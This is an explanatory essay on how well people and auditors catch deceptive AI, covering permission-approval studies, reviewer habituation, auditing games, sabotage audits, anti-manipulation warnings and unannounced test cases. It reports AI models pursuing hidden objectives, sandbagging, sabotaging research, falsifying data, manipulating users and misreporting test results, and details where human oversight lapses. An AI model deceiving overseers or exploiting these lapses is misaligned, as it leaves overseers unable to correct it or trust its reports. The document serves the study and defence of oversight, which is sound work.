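*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes what amounts to a field test of overseers. The researchers submitted work written entirely by AI to five undergraduate psychology modules at Britain's University of Reading. They generated 33 students' worth of answers, according to Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*. The markers, who didn't know they were taking part in a test, graded these answers alongside real students' work.

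The markers and the rest of the examination system missed 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions earned grades half a boundary higher than real students did.

Catching cheats is part of a marker's job, and by 2024 almost all academics must have known that students might use chatbots. Evidently, this did not make them suspicious of particular scripts. The quality of the AI's work may even have helped it escape detection, because markers look for weak arguments and mistakes, and a good answer gives them little reason to wonder who wrote it.

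The result is an imperfect measure of how well people detect AI deception, because the falsehood concerned who wrote the answers rather than what they said, and the deceivers were researchers posing as students. The 94% miss rate also has no matching false-alarm rate. Some of the real students may have used AI themselves, so even a count of the real scripts that markers questioned would not show how many suspicions were wrong. Markers might also have had doubts they thought too weak to report. Still, this system caught about 6% when nobody had told markers that a test was under way, far below the laboratory hit rate.

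### Approving what an agent asks to do

Coding agents have made many of their users overseers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and said that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests.

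Careful reviewers can still have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but a plan is easier to read than a command, and people can reject one simply because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how carefully people read permission requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

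The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers seem to have lost concentration, although those who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

The dangerous command got past these reviewers without any deception. It was in the text of the request, so to catch it a tester only had to read it and know what it did. Actions that an agent describes misleadingly would presumably get through more often.

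The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the 13.6% figure to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the company doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Even so, the figure is the most direct measurement available of what people catch while approving an agent's actions, and the gap between it and a laboratory hit rate of 48% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

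Many actions never reach a reviewer. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions and give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

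But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), so they aren't simply giving up on oversight. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could work well for visible mistakes but depends on noticing that something is wrong.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do harm without leaving any trace in the code, for example by reading a password file. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear about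 more incidents and face more approval requests. The sample came from social media and a recruitment platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Reading a request closely may not help if it contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone through on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a request that didn't make its effects clear. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

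### Whether reviewers relax over time

If routine makes reviewers less careful, they should become more lenient the longer they work with AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in public software projects on GitHub. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months.

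Reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably approving changes out of habit. They point out that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They also argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely and commenting as often.

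The last argument is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code. People approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but the study can't show whether they missed more problems. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence on that point because every tester faced a clearly dangerous command.

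Which explanation is right may not matter much for catching deception. A reviewer who checks less closely because an agent's code has become reliable is making a sensible choice about bugs, but is then less likely to notice the rare change that the agent has described dishonestly.

### Auditors who know what they are looking for

Audits of AI models show what people can do under better conditions. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

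In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game. They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and also trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

This is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden aim even when the model won't admit to it, but three successes out of four are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also knew there might be something to find, so the game could not measure how often an overseer would become suspicious enough to start searching.

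Success also depends on what auditors can examine. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which auditors could message the models and read their replies but could not look inside them. With only this access, the auditors could not identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability.

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, since people can't search again for a behaviour once they know what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and let the agent make ten guesses about each model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Its success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3%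 on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Although these rates don't apply to people, they suggest that finding one hidden objective in one model is a poor guide to the chances of finding the next.

### Audits in 2026

Two audits from 2026 had nearly opposite results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the auditor was an Anthropic researcher who does similar work before the company releases a model. He had two hours to decide which of five models the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic. An automated agent had already run about 2,100 test conversations with the models and summarised the results.

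He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

The automated agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual conversations, including statements that they intended to sabotage the company, but the agent omitted this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report. The auditor, who was trained and knew what to look for, found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

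But the saboteurs were easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues present the result as evidence that their audits would catch an overt saboteur, and they leave models that conceal their aims or recognise tests to future work.

Auditors did much worse against someone trying not to be caught. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert played a deceptive AI researcher. The expert carried out ten research projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach the wrong conclusion. The 25 auditors knew that each project they received had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. For each project, they had 90 minutes of working time, a full record of the work, help from AI models and permission to run their own experiments.

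Across 104 audits, auditors could barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the auditor of the sabotaged project would be the more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and this difference was not statistically significant. Auditors fully identified what the saboteur had done in only 17% of their opportunities to do so. For nearly half of the individual acts of sabotage, no auditor identified even part of what had been done.

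The auditors' 59% is close to the festival players' score and corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.32, not far above the average for people judging human lies. The auditors had far more evidence than either group, but they faced a more capable deceiver, who had seen the honest results before deciding how to falsify them, an advantage a real AI saboteur might not have.

The auditors in the two studies also had different tasks. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor could flag a model based on a few incriminating conversations among thousands. An auditor who has to judge a single piece of work, as most reviewers do, can't rely on evidence from the system's other output.

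The auditors' flags would be even less useful outside the experiment, where sabotage would be rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and auditors performed as they did in the study, only about 1.6% of flagged projects would be sabotaged. This assumes that auditors would stay as alert as they were when half the projects were suspect, which the research on rare targets makes doubtful.

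Few organisations could spend 90 minutes auditing each routine change. A reviewer who receives 20 changes a day would need 30 hours to audit them all.

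## Safeguards for users who are not on guard

Few users will spend 90 minutes auditing an AI system, and most don't see checking it as their job. A safeguard can make users more suspicious, which lowers their criterion for judging a message deceptive, or help them tell deceptive messages from honest ones, which raises their sensitivity. It can also protect them without doing either, for example by keeping a hidden sponsor out of the conversation.

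Researchers who test such safeguards usually measure what people believe or choose afterwards, which can differ from what they notice. Someone may resist a chatbot's advice without being able to say what was wrong with it. Conversely, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people recognized that an assistant was steering their purchases but still often chose what it promoted.

### A short warning before a political conversation

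In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Unlike the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, this warning also covers deception.

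In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers had told the chatbot to change each person's opinion, nearly always by arguing against the person's initial view. Participants gave their opinions before and after the conversation, mostly on 100-point scales.

Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side. The warning reduced this movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

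The 48% reduction depends on how one averages the results. Averaging points instead of percentages gives a reduction of 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4. But some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who first give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and because the chatbot argued against their starting view, this drift would look like persuasion. The warning may therefore have prevented a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure indicates.

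The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether the warning helped anyone spot a misleading argument. Participants may instead have given less weight to everything the chatbot said. They also read the warning just before a conversation about a single topic. A notice that people have seen many times would probably have less effect. In the experiment with tampered AI agents, most people overlooked the disclaimer.

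### A warning that made no difference

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University found no such protection in a study of biased autocomplete, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 2,582 people wrote short essays on debatable issues across two experiments. As some of them typed, an AI model suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had set up the model to favour one side.

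In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

Few participants realised what was happening. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

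The second experiment tested whether telling people about the AI's bias would reduce its influence. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people on issues such as fracking and the death penalty, then had them write about one of the issues weeks later. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised the researchers, because warnings and debriefings had protected people from misinformation in earlier studies.

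The failed debriefing also differed from the successful corrections by Costello and colleagues, which rebutted specific claims. The essay writers learned only that the tool was biased, which did little to help them work out which of their opinions to reconsider.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the two AI systems influenced people in different ways. When a chatbot argues against someone's opinion, they can see that it disagrees with them, and a warning gives them a reason to discount what it says. With autocomplete, people write the argument themselves. Williams-Ceci suggests that they may then adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's side of the issue easier to bring to mind. A warning may not make people doubt thoughts that seem to be their own. The weaker effect of the list fits this explanation. Mor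 Naaman, the study's senior author, now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

The wording of the warnings could also matter. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to ChatGPT's notice about mistakes, while the political warning mentioned motives and manipulation. But Naaman says his team told people the AI would be biased, so the difference in wording may be small. The autocomplete experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from warnings, since it divided 1,097 people among four topics and several groups.

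*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that warnings work better against an opponent. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation.

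A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Two stronger banners added that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and one also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. People who saw the stronger banners considered the chatbot less objective and trusted it less. But the banners had little or no effect on how sure people were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be how flattery influences them.

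The contrast between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title implies. The stronger banners lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 to 0.09. The second effect was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect worth detecting. The banners may therefore have a small benefit, though the experiment rules out a large one.

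### Help during the conversation

Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need help at the moment the AI is influencing them. *AI Watchdog* tested this with an animated dog that sits next to the chat. A separate AI model checks each of the chatbot's messages for five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. When it flags a possible case, the dog barks, names the pattern and asks the user to reconsider the message.

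The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script at set points. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of 30. The table shows how often each group went along with the script's suggestions.

| Group | Followed the steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
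| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Barking dog, warning easy to dismiss | 53.7% |
| Barking dog, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the group whose warning was easy to dismiss differed significantly from the group without help. Requiring a written reply had no detectable extra benefit and may have made the warning less effective, although the two warning groups did not differ significantly from each other.

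The dog changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. When participants were asked afterwards how present manipulation had been, those with the easily dismissed warning gave an average of 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those without help. This is odd because the dog named suspected manipulation on their screens. Perhaps they saw no need to flag messages that the dog had already pointed out, or took its questions as prompts to compare options. Groups of 30 may also have been too small to detect a moderate rise in awareness.

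It's unclear whether the dog helped people tell good advice from bad. In the group with the easily dismissed warning, it barked at an average of about nine of the ten messages meant to be manipulative and four of the 18 that weren't, so nearly a third of its barks were false alarms. The percentages in the table cover only the steered suggestions, so they don't show whether people learned to pick out the bad suggestions or became reluctant to accept any.

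Smith and colleagues gave people more detailed help. Their interface, DISARM, interrupts after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply shows whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on a reply see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

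The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 250 people without the DISARM interface, and by 3.3 points among the 238 who had it. Those with the interface also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 out of 7) and were less inclined to act on it.

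Fewer than 5% of messages from people with DISARM challenged the chatbot's motives, while about 40% continued the conversation without any resistance. The more often people went along, the closer they tended to end up to the chatbot's position, though people who were easier to persuade may also have been more likely to go along.

DISARM had information that a real safeguard would usually lack. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. When they had an AI model label 100 replies from the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was close to chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so even careful readers often disagree about what counts as manipulation.

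The model behind the barking dog did better, probably because its task was easier. In one scripted pattern, the chatbot had to claim to remember a human experience, such as smelling fresh bread. Current tools may be able to catch manipulation this crude, but the DISARM results give little reason to trust them with subtler manipulation.

### What warnings do to honest answers

Because honest answers are far more common than deceptive ones, a warning that makes users more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart can lead them to reject many honest answers for each deceptive one they avoid. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and that a warning makes users reject an extra 10% of both the honest and the deceptive answers. They would avoid 10 more deceptive answers but reject 990 more honest ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if believing a deceptive answer did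 more than 99 times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. That might be true for a request to transfer someone's savings, but it is unlikely to be true for a recipe.

Testing whether a warning has this drawback requires measuring belief in both true and false content, which the experiments described so far in this section did not do. Research on misinformation offers better evidence, although it concerns news and public claims rather than chatbot answers.

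*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw a fact-check, tips on spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation, and then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, almost all these measures lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The results in Hong Kong were in the same direction but not statistically significant. A second survey of the American participants a week later found neither effect.

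Participants in the study by Hoes and colleagues became more doubtful of true claims, even though most of the measures did not change how much they trusted journalists, scientists and other institutions. Orchinik and Rand found that the political warning caused no significant drop in trust in generative AI, and took this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. But stable trust in AI doesn't show that people would still believe an accurate chatbot, and Orchinik and Rand say researchers should investigate whether they would.

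Research on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, found a similar general doubt. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fake video of someone appearing to admit guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist made them less likely to think the person was guilty, but no more likely to think the video was fake. They would probably have discounted a genuine confession too. A specific warning that this video was fake convinced more people, but the video still influenced some of those who believed the warning.

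Teaching people what to look for may improve their judgement without making them more cynical. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of four briefings or none. The fullest briefing taught them to recognise persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. It also reminded them that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. Each person then rated the believability of 20 claims. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by an AI model.

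The full briefing did not measurably reduce belief in true claims, which averaged 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7 in all five groups. The gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing, but this difference was not significant. The briefing did help with claims on unfamiliar topics, where the gap grew by 0.42 points, though the true gain could be close to zero.

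The reminder about persuasive language seems to matter for some AI models that judge claims. When Guo and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it did with no briefing. Anyone who uses an AI model to screen messages for manipulation should therefore test it on honest messages too.

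Other researchers are more optimistic about training. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis that found that teaching people about manipulation techniques improves their ability to tell true from false. It also suggests that the design of the experiments may cause some of the increased scepticism seen in them. This would fit Street's theory that people adjust to the mix of truths and lies they expect.

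Even good training helps only if people remember to use it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that trained people are better than untrained people at recognising manipulation techniques when researchers ask about them, but that it's unclear whether they also spot the techniques unprompted.

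### Protection that does not depend on noticing

Limits on hidden sponsorship could protect users who never suspect anything. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people were more than twice as likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot was told to promote sponsored books as when it was neutral, and neither labels nor a later explanation undid much of this effect.

On this evidence, a rule that only requires disclosure would do little, while a ban on instructing chatbots to promote products could remove most of the effect. But these results come from one product and one kind of shop. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't normally see a chatbot's instructions. A regulator would need access to them or have to rely on audits like those Velez and colleagues recommend.

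Developers can also try to build models that don't deceive. This would protect every user without making anyone doubt honest answers. The evidence that it can work is encouraging but indirect. When Costello and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracy theories less than half as much as it had in a separate study without that restriction. In Apollo Research's simulated project, GPT-6 Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra often identified the scenario as a test.

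These results show that a model's rate of deception can change a great deal with its instructions or from one version to the next. The rate can also rise, as it did for false claims about tools between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Training may not help if a company deploying the model instructs it to mislead people and the model complies.

Smith and colleagues suggest using a model's internal plan to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it. They also argue that a model should respond when a user objects, for instance by presenting the other side or dropping its hidden aim. They tested neither idea. Blocking replies would work only if the plan revealed the manipulation. In their experiment it did, because the researchers required the chatbot to state its tactic.

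Users can benefit from easy ways to check an AI's answers even if they don't suspect deception, though checking still takes some effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones, which most warnings have not clearly done.

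But people often skip even an easy check, as many did in Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health advice. The Paris trip shows the same problem. The chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, and participants could see this by following links to the two Google listings. Half of the people without help (15 people) chose it anyway, compared with 13% (four people) of those who saw the easily dismissed warning. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a timely prompt can get people to use information already available to them.

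A safer design would show the evidence without waiting for the user to ask. A travel assistant could display the price and rating next to every hotel, and a coding tool could put the actual test results beside the agent's claim that the tests passed. The evidence would have to come from a source the AI system can't alter. This would expose many false statements, but not deception by omission.

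## Safeguards for overseers and how to measure their catch rate

An organisation that pays reviewers to check an AI system's work can measure how much deception they catch. The organisation controls what they see, so it can add deceptive items and count how many they report.

### Unannounced test cases

Suppose a company's reviewers each check 20 code changes a day from an AI agent. Someone outside the team takes an honest change and makes the agent's report misleading, for example by saying every test passed when the log shows the agent skipped half. The change then joins the ordinary queue with its altered report. Reviewers know that the company plants misleading reports, but not when it does so or what they look like. If a reviewer approves the change, a colleague who has the list of planted cases stops it before it reaches the product. The company estimates the catch rate as the share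 of planted cases that reviewers report as deceptive.

Test cases have to be rare because people miss more of what they seldom see. If one change in ten were a test, the measured catch rate would be too high. But rare tests produce data slowly. At one test per 200 changes, each reviewer would get one every ten working days, or about 25 a year. A reviewer who reported two of the 25 would have a measured catch rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Twenty reviewers would see 500 test cases in a year, and 40 reports would put the team's rate between about 6% and 11%. The method can therefore measure a team's catch rate within a year, but not an individual reviewer's.

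Even if only one change in 200 is a test, tests may be more common than serious deception by the agent. If the agent misled reviewers once in 2,000 changes, about ten of every eleven deceptive changes would be tests, and reviewers might start to assume that anything suspicious is a test. The tests may also keep reviewers more alert. The measured catch rate therefore applies to a team that expects tests, and it might not hold if the company stopped testing.

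The test cases need to resemble what AI systems do in practice. Past incidents are a better source than a tester's imagination, and some cases should involve deception by omission. The company should also record what the reviewer thought was wrong, so that it can tell reports of deception from reports of bugs.

Reports about ordinary changes are harder to score, because some may be real deceptions that nobody knew about rather than false alarms. Someone has to investigate them, or at least a random sample.

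The AI-written exam scripts at Reading and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission study were test cases of this kind, although Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have used unannounced test cases for many years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine then shows whether it was artificial. It also displays a message when they miss an artificial threat. The machine records alarms on bags with no added image, so it can provide an approximate false-alarm count as well as a hit rate.

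In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether these records could be used to judge individual screeners. They recommended using a large library of representative threats and combining data over long periods, because each screener sees few test images. They also advised accounting for each image's difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to spot than a pistol lying flat.

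The records can show when people miss things as well as how often. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used them and found that accuracy fell over the course of a shift when bags were arriving quickly. A software company could compare how often reviewers catch test cases at the start and end of a long session.

A projected image tests only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported on a broader test in which undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators were skilled and knew the procedures, so their success rate isn't the miss rate for ordinary smugglers. But the result shows why an organisation should also test the whole chain, from the AI system's output to the person who can stop it.

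### Phishing drills

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages designed to steal passwords or install malicious software. Anyone who clicks the link usually gets a short lesson.

Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues ran the largest recent test of these lessons at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, and reported it in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

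One reason may be that few people studied the lessons. In about three-quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who finished an interactive lesson fell for fewer later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. A hospital that had sent only the first email would have thought its staff were hardly ever fooled. A company that tests its AI reviewers with only one kind of deception could make the same mistake, so it should test several kinds and publish the results for each.

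Click rates are also a poor measure of how many people noticed the deception, because employees who don't click may have found the email boring or never opened it. To estimate the catch rate, we need to know how many people reported the email. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun studied reporting during a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Lessons given to employees after they clicked did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them less so. But employees' reports, taken together, gave the company a practical way to detect new phishing campaigns.

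That success depended on many people receiving similar emails, so a few reports could protect everyone else. But a misleading account of one code change may reach only one reviewer. Pooling reviewers' reports would help most against a model that misleads many of them in the same way.

### From an exercise score to a catch rate

For an overseer to catch a deception, the two steps of suspecting and recognising it are not enough, because the overseer also has to tell someone:

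catch rate = chance of suspecting × chance of recognising × chance of reporting

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent sends reviewers 1,000 deceptive reports. Reviewers become suspicious of 20% of them (200), recognise 60% of those as deceptive (120), and report 70% of the ones they recognise (84), which gives a catch rate of 8.4%.

Suppose the company runs a forewarned exercise with the same reports, telling reviewers that some are deceptive and asking for a verdict on each. Every reviewer is already suspicious, and giving a verdict counts as reporting, so only the middle step, recognising the deception, can fail. If reviewers recognise the same 60%, the exercise score will be about seven times the catch rate.

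The ratio between the two figures is the chance of suspecting multiplied by the chance of reporting, here 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%, so it doesn't depend on how well reviewers recognise deception. The gap would be somewhat smaller if people who become suspicious on their own have better evidence, as the bookshop experiment suggested. With recognition at 80% in ordinary work, the catch rate would be 11.2%.

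An exercise in which reviewers are forewarned can also lead a company to spend money on the wrong step. Training that raised recognition from 60% to 75% would improve the exercise score by 15 points but the catch rate by only about two points, to 10.5%. Two other changes would raise the catch rate more without changing the exercise score. The catch rate would rise to 12% if reviewers reported everything they recognised, and to 16.8% if the share of deceptions that arouse suspicion doubled.

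Unannounced test cases can show where reviewers fail. The review software can record whether a reviewer opened the test log, which is a sign of unprompted doubt. Written comments show whether the reviewer recognised the deception, and the reporting system shows whether anyone reported it. If many reviewers recognise the deception but few report it, the company probably needs an easier way to report, or managers who don't punish people for delaying a release.

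### What a study should report

A laboratory study would be more useful to such a company if it gave enough detail to estimate each of these steps. At a minimum, researchers should publish what participants knew about possible deception, including the wording of consent forms and recruitment notices. They should also give the base rate and report hits and false alarms separately.

Researchers should record what participants do and mention unprompted before asking whether they noticed anything odd, because the question can prompt suspicion. Researchers should also report where the deception came from, such as an instruction to lie, tampered tools or the model's own behaviour.

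The table applies these points to four of the experiments described earlier.

| Experiment | What participants knew | Share deceptive | False alarms | Unprompted measure | Source of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues | One of two chatbots could lie | Half | Inseparable from misses | None | Model with permission to lie |
| Li and colleagues | AI output can be risky | All | Not measurable | None | Tampered material, memory or tools |
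| Sabour and colleagues | The study concerned personalised help | About two-thirds | 0% to 2.5% | Written impressions | Model with a hidden aim |
| Anthropic's permission test | They were under evaluation | One request per session | Not published | Refusing the request | Researchers replaced the text |

Sabour and colleagues come closest to what an organisation would need, but they studied users facing hypothetical problems and instructed their model to manipulate them. None of the four studies measured how often overseers catch a model that deceives them without instructions from the researchers.

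### When people overrule an accurate lie detector

An AI system that checks every item could flag deception that busy reviewers don't suspect, but reviewers might not believe it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with 373 people, who each judged ten written statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements were deceptive. Participants saw a verdict on every statement from what they thought was an AI lie detector, on a scale from confidently deceptive to confidently truthful, and gave their own verdict on the same scale.

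Loconte and colleagues used a fictitious detector. They knew which statements were true, so they could set its verdicts to be right either 89% or 54% of the time. They scored both the participants and the detector by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants scored 0.76 with the accurate detector's help, while the detector alone scored 0.90. With the poor detector's help, participants scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

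The accurate detector did help. The average sensitivity (d') of 0.24 in Bond and DePaulo corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, so the participants' 0.76 is far better than people usually manage. But they could have done much better by copying the detector's answers, since its d' was about 1.8 and theirs was about 1.0.

Participants were especially resistant to accusations of deception. When the detector called a statement deceptive, they moved an average of 19 points from its verdict towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, compared with only five points the other way when it called a statement truthful. They also moved further from confident verdicts than from hesitant ones, partly because anyone who prefers the middle of the scale will end up further from an extreme verdict. But that preference would apply equally to deceptive and truthful verdicts, so it can't explain why participants resisted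 accusations more.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people want strong grounds before they call someone a liar, as truth-default theory predicts. They also found that participants who thought they could outperform the detector deviated more from its verdicts. The participants had no money at stake and were judging other people, so reviewers may be more willing to accept an accusation against a machine.

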